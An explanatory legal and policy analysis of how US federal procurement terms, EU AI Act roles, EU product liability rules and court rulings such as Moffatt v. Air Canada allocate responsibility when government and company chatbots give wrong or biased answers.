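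The government also reserves the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports tests for bias. She objects to pairing them with this phrase, which "could mean very different things to different people", because officials might use it to reject a supplier over content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, also thinks an official could still try to pressure a vendor, but that the shorter text leaves less opportunity for it than the drafts did.

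America.gov is a realistic test of that concern. On its first day, the chatbot told reporters that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. An official who disliked that answer could have called it ideological. The supplier could reasonably have replied that the content was not unsolicited, because the reporters had asked, and that the clause requires contractors to put accuracy first. But a supplier that wants to keep a large federal customer may prefer not to argue.

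### Choosing suppliers and reporting problems

The clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an AI agent or a similar product in which the model is a material feature. GSA now expressly includes document and productivity tools with AI features, a category that seems to cover the Microsoft chat tool used at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The contract leaves out the clause if only the contractor's internal systems use the model.

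A prime contractor must use "best efforts" to carry out due diligence when it selects and oversees subcontractors. It must show this through flow-down terms, written attestations from subcontractors and records of its own checks. US lawyers usually take "best efforts" to require more than "reasonable efforts", though courts don't always distinguish between the two.

Either standard is weaker than the March draft, which made a prime contractor responsible for its cloud host's violation however carefully it had chosen the host. Under the final text, a contractor that checked properly can argue that it did what it promised. But Will also reports that the prime contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause, so a dispute over a subcontractor's failure could be decided for or against the contractor.

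The contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. GSA's March draft set a 72-hour deadline for reporting confirmed or suspected security incidents, but a contractor can violate the clause without an intrusion, for instance by keeping government data it should have deleted.

The contractor has a separate deadline of seven calendar days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens guardrails or behavioural limits, or makes the answers less truthful. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found (Zava 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). The seven days start when the contractor identifies such a change, so they never start if it doesn't check, and the agency may learn of a change long after it takes effect. Suppose a contractor updates a model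 on 2 November, discovers on 20 November that the new version omits exceptions more often, and reports this on 27 November. The agency has by then used the worse version for 25 days.

The contractor sends these notices to the government. If officials themselves had told the America.gov chatbot to decline political questions, the contractor would have had nothing to report. The clause also gives the public no right to see changes made by either side.

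### Replacement models, tests and records

Before replacing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the government access to the old and new versions side by side. The minimum period is 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. An agency that has not prepared test questions in advance will probably spend that time writing them instead of comparing the versions.

The agency has less protection when a third party decides to retire the model, as is usually the case when an integrator rents one. The contractor then has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic notified developers on 30 September that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November. A contractor that used all five business days would have told its agency on 7 October,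 leaving 54 days. An agency that needs eight weeks to repeat its acceptance test would have been two days short.

The government may run its own automated tests on the assistant as its users see it, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the necessary tools. Testing the model alone reveals little about how an assistant behaves with its own instructions, documents and filters. GSA's March draft also let the government keep its test questions secret. But an agency can choose not to use its right to test the system, or its right to suspend the system at any time. New York's officials left the MyCity chatbot running for 22 months after journalists published their tests of it, though they could have switched it off at any time.

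When compliance depends on how the model is configured, the contractor must provide the guidance, documentation and technical means to configure it to comply. An agency whose own staff write the system prompt could use this requirement to ask the contractor how to make the model indicate when a passage doesn't answer the question.

The contractor must also summarize the steps between question and answer, covering recorded intermediate actions, choices between models, retrieval sources and any access by human reviewers. In the clause, GSA describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", which is sensible because a model's account of its own steps can be wrong. A greater weakness is that the duty covers only what the system performs and records. In its March draft, GSA had asked for links to the material behind each answer and relevant excerpts from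 it. If a required capability doesn't exist when the government awards the contract, the final text lets the contractor offer an alternative while developing it on a best-effort basis. Zava advises buyers to request one of these summaries during a pilot and check what is missing.

When a contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data, including search indexes, caches and backups, and document the deletion, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. Deletion could destroy the only record of what the assistant told someone who complains a year later, so an agency with open complaints should first export the conversations or direct the contractor in writing to keep them.

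### Whether duties should follow the data

Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, wrote to GSA in the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Nvidia makes AI chips and also publishes models. Its argument is strongest for models that anyone can download, because the publisher may never learn that an integrator is using its model, may have no contract with that integrator, and can't see what an agency asks. PSC called the June flow-downs unworkable for such developers. A prime contractor that could not get a required signature would have had to drop the model. Technology companies objected that the draft might exclude open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

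A rule based on data is also easier to check, because an auditor can find out whether an agency's questions passed through a company's servers. It is easier to dispute whether that company is an "operator", an "integrator" or a "service provider", especially when one firm trains the model, hosts it and sells the finished application.

BSA, an association of software companies, asked GSA to limit the clause to model developers and to leave out retrieval systems and knowledge bases. It argued that companies that only provide a service based on a model would probably be unable to comply, unless they had built a custom system for the government. BSA's proposal is nearly the opposite of Nvidia's, which would move duties away from model developers. Both proposals would suit many of the companies behind them, which is a reason to examine the arguments closely but not to dismiss them.

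BSA's exclusion would be a serious loss for users of government assistants, because the clause would not cover retrieval misses like the one in the permit example.

The best argument for assigning duties by role is that the company that handles the data often can't fix the model. If an OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts keeps misreading rules, Microsoft processes the questions, but only OpenAI can correct the model. The June draft would have set separate terms for the developer, but under the final text OpenAI may not count as a subcontractor in that arrangement, because it never handles the government's data.

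Because the duties attach to data, the definition of data is also very important. GSA added a definition of "government usage context", which covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. A single record may be enough, or several taken together. For example, usage logs might show that an office had suddenly begun asking hundreds of questions about one company. Will notes that the definition resembles a test Tillipman proposed in July. Tillipman thinks the definition clarifies the line between protecting the government's information and making products worse or driving suppliers away, though she sees much work left to do.

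A better clause would use both principles. Terms about privacy, storage and deletion would apply to whoever handles the data, while duties to investigate and repair would fall on whoever controls the faulty part. A developer that publishes a free model and sells no support would have no duties to the government, and the integrator that chose the model would take them on instead. GSA would have to restore some of the definitions it removed, but these could be short, covering who can change the model, who can change the instructions and search, and who can change the filters.

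Some companies would resist any such addition. Palantir had called on GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, found many improvements in the final text but said that several parts could still keep companies out of the public sector. Compliance is a real burden, particularly for a small integrator that must collect attestations from much larger firms. Agencies are affected too, through higher prices or fewer bids.

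### The wrong permit answer under the final text

The food stalls in the opening example belong to a city, so the clause would not normally apply. Suppose instead that they were in a federal park, and that the agency running the park bought its assistant in November 2026 on a GSA contract containing the clause. A contractor built the assistant using another company's model, hosted on a third company's servers. The assistant gives the stallholder the same wrong answer about the $80 fine.

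The false answer counts as government data because the model produced it under the contract, so the clause governs who may keep and use it. It is much less certain that the contractor has done anything wrong. The contractor promised reasonable efforts, and an assistant that is right 95% of the time might well meet that standard. One wrong answer probably isn't a material violation, so the 72-hour notice would not apply. The seven-day notice would apply only if a material change had made the answers worse.

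| Cause of the wrong answer | What the clause offers the agency | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated page | A record of the retrieval source, if the system keeps one | The agency must find and remove its own old page |
| Retrieval miss | Reasonable efforts to configure the model for accuracy | Whether "configuring the LLM" includes the search; the record may omit pages the search passed over |
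| Prompt discourages clarifying questions | The same duty if the contractor wrote the prompt; guidance if the agency did | Which of them has to correct it, and when |
| Misreading by the model | Tests on the live assistant; notice if an update caused a material decline | The model maker may fall outside the flow-down |
| Filter removed the caveat | Notice if a material filter change made answers less truthful | The contractor may regard a stricter filter as an improvement and report nothing |

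In this case, the agency's most useful right is to test the assistant. Staff could ask the live assistant the stallholder's question 20 times. If it answers "no fine" 14 times, they have a fault that the contractor can reproduce. They could then ask for the retrieval record and guidance on the settings, and suspend the assistant while the contractor works on the fault. They could also argue that reasonable efforts would have included testing questions about deadlines before launch. That argument would be stronger if 10,000 people had received the same answer, because a careful contractor would probably have noticed.

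The agency would have more trouble insisting on a repair by a particular date. GSA set no repair deadline in its March draft, and neither Will nor *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists one among the final duties. The draft did require a channel through which the government could report operational concerns without first classifying them as incidents, which would help here in a modest way. An agency that wants certainty could put such a channel in its own order, with a deadline for the contractor's reply. Zava recommends that private buyers borrow from the clause in a similar way but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power, advice that would also suit a city.

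The clause takes precedence over conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. A supplier can't use its standard terms to avoid the seven-day notice, for example. But the clause displaces only terms that conflict with it. A supplier could argue that its disclaimer of accuracy is compatible with a promise of reasonable efforts, since it promised only to try. Its cap on liability and its exclusion of indirect losses might also survive if the clause doesn't deal with compensation for misled users.

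The clause does address the cost of removing a failed system. If the agency ends a $500,000 order for cause, the contractor owes at most 25% of the order's value, or $125,000, towards decommissioning. If moving the data and closing the system cost $200,000, the agency pays the remaining $75,000. None of this money goes to the stallholder. The contractor's notices go to the government, so the stallholder may never learn that anyone found the fault unless the agency decides to contact its users.

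## How European Union law divides duties between provider and deployer

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on any organisation that fills a certain role, whatever its contracts contain, whereas the US clause binds only companies that sign a contract containing it. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026, before most of its rules began to apply.

Under the EU AI Act, the maker of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task and be built into other organisations' products, has duties towards the organisations that build on it. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses a system under its own authority. The Act has no separate role for the integrator, unlike GSA's June draft in the United States. An integrator that sells a chatbot under its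 own brand is the provider. If an agency commissions a chatbot and puts its own name on it, the agency is both provider and deployer, and the integrator is only its contractor.

Most of the duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help public authorities decide who gets benefits or help employers select staff.

| Role | Duties for any chatbot | Further duties if the system is high-risk |
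|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Documents for those who build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | A written agreement with the provider on information, technical access and help |
| Provider | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, marking generated text so that software can detect it, and supporting staff training | Risk management, logging, human oversight, an appropriate level of accuracy, a conformity assessment, monitoring after launch and incident reports |
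| Deployer | Supporting staff training | Following the instructions for use, assigning competent people to oversee the system, keeping logs for at least six months and reporting serious incidents to the provider; public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights |

### What a model maker owes those who build on its model

Since 2 August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to give anyone who intends to build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to comply with the AI Act. An annex sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the technical means of connecting the model to other software, the maximum size of its inputs and information about its training data.

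In the earlier example of a service that ignored everything after page 50 of a document, an integrator could compare the documented limit on input size with what the service did. But the annex doesn't require the maker to report how often the model misreads a passage, or to investigate when a customer finds that it does.

The makers of free, open-source models with public weights don't have to provide these documents unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a "systemic risk".

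The provider of a finished system that is high-risk and the suppliers of its parts must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. This covers suppliers of models, tools and services, so it could include a cloud host. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), exempts open-source tools but not open-source general-purpose models. It also makes breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A model maker supplying a high-risk system could therefore no longer rely entirely on standard terms that promise the integrator almost nothing.

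### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains that the communication must be direct. The rule therefore probably does not apply when an official uses a chatbot to draft a reply to a resident's email.

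The duty falls on the provider of the chatbot. It doesn't cover general-purpose models, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, although their makers may add transparency measures voluntarily. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duty began. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the guidelines aren't binding, but that the Commission intends them to shape how national regulators enforce the rule.

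This rule does little about wrong answers. People using New York's chatbot knew it was a chatbot, and it still wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of workers' tips.

### When a public body becomes the provider

An agency that buys a finished high-risk system starts as its deployer. It becomes the provider, with nearly all of the duties in the table, if it puts its own name on the system or makes a substantial modification. The same happens if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk. If the agency rebrands the system, its contract with the seller can divide the duties differently.

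A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't plan for it when assessing the system, and it changes the system's purpose or affects its compliance. Suppose a city buys software that recommends whether to grant housing benefit. Entering this year's income limits would not be a substantial modification if the seller had planned for annual updates. Training the software further on the city's own past decisions probably would be, unless the seller had planned for that too. A city could also become a provider without meaning to, by telling its benefits staff to assess applications with a chatbot it bought to answer the public's questions.

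The original provider must then help the new one. Under the 2026 amendments, this includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor can do this with one sentence in its terms, and most cautious vendors probably will. The city would then be legally responsible for documenting a system whose inner workings it can't inspect.

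Fines might not put much pressure on the city either, because each member state decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules for benefits, education and employment were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them by 16 months because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the start date for model makers did not change.

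| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model makers; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking by generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including benefits, education and employment |
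| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems for public authorities that were already in use when the rules began to apply |

The last date gives agencies a reason to buy early. A benefits system that goes into service in November 2027 could operate for almost three years before it has to comply, if nobody significantly changes its design. That condition may be hard to meet for a system built on a language model. New York changed the model behind MyCity twice in two months, and replacing the model seems much more likely to count as a significant design change than adding a sentence to the system prompt.

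### Austria's careers chatbot

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, introduced a careers chatbot, the Berufsinfomat, at the start of 2024. The AMS developed it with the AI firm Goodguys, and it ran on OpenAI's ChatGPT. In *Erfahrungen aus dem AMSÖ-Workshop „KI in der Bildungs- und Berufsberatung“*, Nemeth and Steiner (2024) described it to careers advisers as ChatGPT plus information from AMS web pages. According to the OECD's *Berufsinfomat* (2025), it answers questions about jobs and training in several languages, using material otherwise spread over three German-language databases.

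Users soon complained that the Berufsinfomat recommended science courses to men and humanities to women. The OECD's *Austrian Employment Chatbot Reproduces Gender Bias* (2024) reports that the complaints led to efforts to correct the answers. That entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is better evidence of the complaints than of how often the chatbot gave such advice. Prietl (2024) also cites the Berufsinfomat as an example of how chatbots can reproduce gender stereotypes.

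The AMS continued to support the project. In *Mit unserem KI-Tool AMS-Berufsinfomat haben wir im AMS also eine schlagkräftige Antwort*, Mader, who heads the agency's work on careers information and research, called it a powerful answer to the challenges AI poses for careers information. In July 2025 the OECD's entry still described the chatbot as open to everyone with internet access, and to all AMS staff.

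A pair of screenshots can't show that a chatbot treats men and women differently, because its answers vary anyway. A fair test would ask the same question 100 times as a man and 100 times as a woman, changing nothing else. If engineering came up in 70 of the men's answers and 40 of the women's, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tests.

The test wouldn't show whether the stereotype came from OpenAI's model, the system prompt or the AMS's own job descriptions. An investigator could narrow this down by repeating the test without the AMS documents, and then with different instructions. The easiest fix would be to tell the model to ignore the user's gender, but it might then omit a course or grant reserved for women in technical jobs. A better instruction would allow such additions while keeping the main recommendations the same regardless of gender.

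The AI Act was not yet in force when people complained about the AMS chatbot. If the AMS launched the same chatbot today, OpenAI would be the model maker and the AMS would be both provider and deployer. The AMS would count as the provider because it had the system developed and offers it under its own name. On this reading, Goodguys, the integrator, would have no separate duties under the Act, however much of the prompt it wrote. If the AMS wanted Goodguys to have a duty to correct the answers, it would have to put that in their contract.

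### Whether careers advice is high-risk

The Act lists the high-risk uses, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply the list to examples. A tool that recommends courses to students isn't high-risk if only students use it, because no school is using it to place them. A tool that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker and shows the result to nobody else isn't high-risk either. But a system is high-risk if an employment agency's caseworkers use it to match people with vacancies, because it affects which candidates employers see.

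By these examples, the Berufsinfomat is probably not high-risk when a member of the public asks it about careers, but its availability to AMS staff makes this less certain. If the AMS intended caseworkers to use it in deciding which vacancies to offer someone, it would resemble the matching system. Classification depends on the purpose the provider defines, not on how an individual caseworker uses the chatbot, so an AMS document describing it as a source of general information would be important evidence.

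The draft divides benefits chatbots in a similar way. It classes a chatbot as high-risk if it answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular person's application, but excludes a tool that matches people with suitable support services and fills in their applications, as long as it isn't meant to evaluate whether they qualify. A chatbot that only informs the public would also usually fall outside the strictest rules in the US budget office's memorandum. Even software that assesses permit applications may fall outside the EU's high-risk list, since the EU cites such software as an example of how systems that are not high-risk can be biased.

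Some systems on the list can still be exempt if they do only a narrow or preparatory task and don't build profiles of people. The draft gives the example of software that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, provided the official reviews the relevant information in the reports. This exemption seems too generous, because omissions are as easy to miss in these summaries as in the clinical ones at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Commission is stricter about systems made of several parts, which it treats as one system if together they influence an individual decision. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rules by selling the search and the model separately.

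For a chatbot that isn't high-risk, the AMS would have to tell users that they are dealing with AI, mark its text as AI-generated and support staff training. The Act would not require it to set an accuracy level, keep logs or report serious incidents. Providers and deployers of such systems don't have to look for bias, but the 2026 amendments let them use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to do so when strictly necessary.

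There is a good argument for this light treatment, because people can ignore careers advice and strict rules for every advice tool would also cover simple online quizzes. But people give more weight to advice from an employment service, and officials may never see its effects. If the chatbot steers a school-leaver away from engineering, she doesn't apply for the course and has no decision to challenge. The Act could address this by requiring public bodies to test their advice tools for accuracy and bias, without imposing the full set of high-risk duties.

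### Serious incidents

Providers of high-risk systems must report "serious incidents" to a national regulator. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly causes one of these results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

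The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as it establishes that the system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for the disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately. The provider must also investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has informed the authorities. This would prevent an integrator from rewriting a prompt and leaving no trace of the old one before the authorities are informed.

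If one company made both the system and its underlying model, the report usually goes to the Commission's AI Office, which passes the relevant information to a national regulator. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that makers of models with systemic risk have separate reporting duties.

The Commission published draft guidance on incident reports in September 2025 and planned to apply the final version from August 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The EU postponed the article that defines high-risk systems but not the reporting article, so providers of benefits or employment systems probably have nothing to report before December 2027.

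A wrong answer about a benefit deadline would rarely count as a reportable incident. If it cost someone €2,000, a lawyer might call that harm to property, but would have to show that the harm was serious and that property includes a payment the person never received. The Berufsinfomat's advice is more likely to count. EU law prohibits sex discrimination in access to vocational guidance, so systematically giving women different careers advice could breach a duty that protects fundamental rights. A&O Shearman gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of a reportable incident. Even so, the AMS would have to report the advice only if the chatbot were a high-risk system, which it probably isn't.

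The 2026 amendments let equality bodies obtain, through the regulator, documents that organisations keep under the Act, but there may be hardly any for a chatbot that isn't high-risk.

### The EU's model contract clauses

A public buyer can ask for more than the Act requires. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are terms that a buyer can attach to its main contract. The Commission calls them a working document and doesn't treat them as its official position.

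The supplier must test the system before delivery against measures and thresholds the parties set in advance, and must do so in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks. It must hand over technical documentation and instructions, and keep the logs it controls until the contract ends, when the buyer receives them. If the supplier has reason to think the system doesn't meet the agreed terms, it must "immediately take the necessary corrective actions" and inform the buyer. An optional clause requires the supplier to help explain individual decisions, which can include disclosing source code.

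This is firmer than the US clause, in which contractors promise only "reasonable efforts" at factual answers. It would also have given New York's auditors a standard to check against, since an annex states the required accuracy. But the buyer and supplier have to write that annex. If they leave it vague, the supplier has promised only "an appropriate level of accuracy", and they can argue about whether 85% is appropriate.

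A supplier that rents its model would take a risk by signing, because it would have to correct faults that only the model maker can repair at their source. A careful supplier would price that work into its bid. It is reasonable to give the supplier this duty, because it chose the model and the agency usually has no contract with the model maker.

A lighter version of the clauses, published on 5 March 2025, covers systems that aren't high-risk. It gives suppliers duties on transparency, risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems*. The Commission's commentary recommends this version where a system could still endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, as the Oregon State Bar notes. The Berufsinfomat fits that description well, but buyers don't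 have to use this version.

The clauses must also work alongside the main contract, which normally sets the price and the limits on liability. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the 2025 update very minor and criticises the commentary for offering little help with combining the documents. How they are combined matters because a supplier could have a strict duty to correct an error and still owe the buyer no more than a year's fees for its consequences.

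### Damage under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People who suffer certain kinds of damage from a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. They may also be able to claim from the maker of a defective component, which could be a language model.

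Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult for the claimant to prove. A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, so the caps in suppliers' standard terms would not limit the claim.

But money lost through bad advice doesn't count as damage by itself. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work. Its introductory text lists "pure economic loss" and discrimination among the harms that don't create liability on their own.

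| Example | Does the directive cover the damage? |
|---|---|
| A stallholder pays an €80 fine after a wrong answer about a permit | No, this is only a financial loss |
| A careers chatbot steers a woman away from engineering | No, discrimination alone isn't enough |
| A false summary leads a doctor to injure a patient | Yes, including earnings lost because of the injury |
| A resident relies on old wildfire information and loses a private home | Yes, but the resident must still show that the software was defective |

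The wildfire claim could also fail because the directive doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case under the older directive about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The court held that the false advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product.

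A chatbot company could argue that its chatbot's false answer is also just information. The resident's best reply would be that a person wrote the newspaper's advice, whereas the software searched an outdated index and composed the answer, which is a defect in how the product works. This seems the better view, but it will remain uncertain until courts decide such cases.

An agency that builds its own assistant might count as the manufacturer. It could object that the directive covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and that providing a free public information service isn't a commercial activity.

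### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped people with financial losses. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 for fault-based claims under national law, which in some countries can cover purely financial harm. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The defendant could then have tried to disprove this. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

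Opponents of the proposal argued that the AI Act and the new product rules already gave companies enough to comply with. National courts also have long experience of deciding who was at fault, and a directive would still have left differences between 27 legal systems. Axel Voss, the member guiding the proposal through the European Parliament, opposed its withdrawal. Supporters of common rules argued that victims can't easily prove what happened inside an AI system, and that companies would face more uncertainty if each country developed its own solution.

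The supporters were right that proof is difficult. The permit example has five possible causes, and the stallholder has none of the logs. But the proposal might not have solved that problem for a government chatbot. Its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, and for other systems a court could presume causation only if it found the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

The proposal's introductory text also excluded cases in which AI only gave advice and a person then decided what to do. The Commission reasoned that these cases are no harder to prove than cases without AI. If the exclusion covered the victim's own decision, a stallholder who waited because a chatbot told him there was no fine would have had to rely on ordinary national law anyway.

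## What a person misled by an official chatbot can recover

Someone who loses money because of a chatbot's wrong answer usually can't rely on the supplier's contract or on EU product liability law, so a claim depends on ordinary national law. The best-known ruling favoured the customer, but the defendant was an airline, and governments have defences that companies don't.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

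Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a refund within a week. The airline refused because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to in its answer, did not allow claims after the trip.

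Moffatt took the dispute to a body in British Columbia that decides small claims. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as a case of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. Moffatt had to prove five things, and succeeded on each:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
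- The statement was misleading, as an airline employee had admitted by email.
- The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, because customers can't know that one part of a website is accurate and another isn't.
- The reliance caused a loss, because Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He also rejected a defence based on Air Canada's contract terms because the airline never supplied them as evidence.

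Moffatt won against Air Canada with a screenshot. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and nobody had to explain why it was wrong. Winning would have been much harder for a claimant who had to identify which part of the system had failed.

Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. Rivers seems to have made a small arithmetic mistake. The two tickets he lists cost $1,640.36 together, but he used $1,630.36, which left Moffatt $10 short.

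The decision binds no court. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it low-level and rather superficial in its analysis. The decision also leaves open what would have happened if Air Canada had produced its contract or placed a clear warning beside the chatbot. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, think South African courts might still adopt its reasoning, though they found no reported South African case about a chatbot.

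### Later rulings against companies

A higher court in Hamm, Germany, rejected similar arguments on 12 May 2026, in a judgment available from the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW. A beauty clinic's chatbot had told a user that the two doctors who ran the clinic were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had completed specialist training, and two of the three titles the chatbot gave them don't exist.

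The clinic said that an outside firm had built the chatbot and that its documents contained no false claims about the doctors. It also argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the error. The court held that the clinic's use of the chatbot was its own commercial conduct and that it was responsible for its IT contractor. After the complaint, the clinic had added an instruction to the prompt and a filter for the German word for "specialist". The judges took this as proof that the clinic controlled the chatbot and could have prevented the error before launch.

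Last, the clinic argued that users know AI makes mistakes and check what it tells them. The court found no basis for this. It reasoned that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot its customers distrusted. The judges did not decide whether a leading question from the user would change the result.

The court ordered the clinic to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each further breach. It also ordered the clinic to pay €260 for the consumer group's warning letter. No misled patient was a party to the case, so none received compensation. The law firm CMS reported in June that the ruling wasn't final, because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

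A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled against Google on 28 May over AI summaries that linked two publishing companies to fraud. It treated the summaries as Google's own content rather than as ordinary search results. The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly, as Connor reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Google said it would appeal. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that a Hamburg court also held the operator of Grok liable for a false claim that an association received government money.

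DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar decision in the United States as of June. It notes that a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, foreseeability and how much of the fault lay with others.

These cases make it hard for a company to blame its chatbot or its contractor. They don't establish that a misled person can recover money from a public body, because the German clinic case depended on rules about commercial practices and Air Canada owed its duty to a paying customer.

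### Wrong advice from the US government

When the New York official said of the Air Canada case, "That can't happen to government", he was setting a standard for the city, but he also described American law fairly accurately. A person who relies on a false statement can sometimes use estoppel, the rule that can stop a party from going back on its word. In three cases that each began with an official's mistake, the Supreme Court has almost ruled out estoppel against the federal government.

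In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), Idaho farmers told a local committee acting for a government insurer that they were replanting 400 of their 460 acres of wheat on land where winter wheat had failed. The committee assured them that the whole crop qualified for insurance. Drought then destroyed most of it. Regulations in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, excluded replanted wheat, and the Supreme Court refused the farmers' claim by five votes to four. It held that people who deal with the government take the risk that an official has exceeded his authority. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, objecting that farmers could hardly be expected to read the Federal Register.

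In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a woman asked a Social Security employee whether she qualified for a survivor's benefit. He wrongly told her no, and she left without applying. His manual told him to advise people who were in doubt to apply in writing, but he didn't. She learned about a year later that she had been eligible. The Court denied her benefits for the extra months she claimed because the law required a written application and the manual had no legal force. A benefits chatbot that tells an eligible person not to bother applying would cause the same loss.

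Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder on a disability pension, asked Navy staff how much he could earn as a bus driver without losing it. They relied on an earnings rule that Congress had changed and gave him an outdated form. He earned too much and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that he couldn't recover the money, because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only when Congress has authorised them, and an official's mistake can't supply that authority. The Court did not rule out estoppel, which would hold the government to what its staff had said, in every case. Richmond was also claiming money from the Treasury, which is different from asking the government to cancel a fine.

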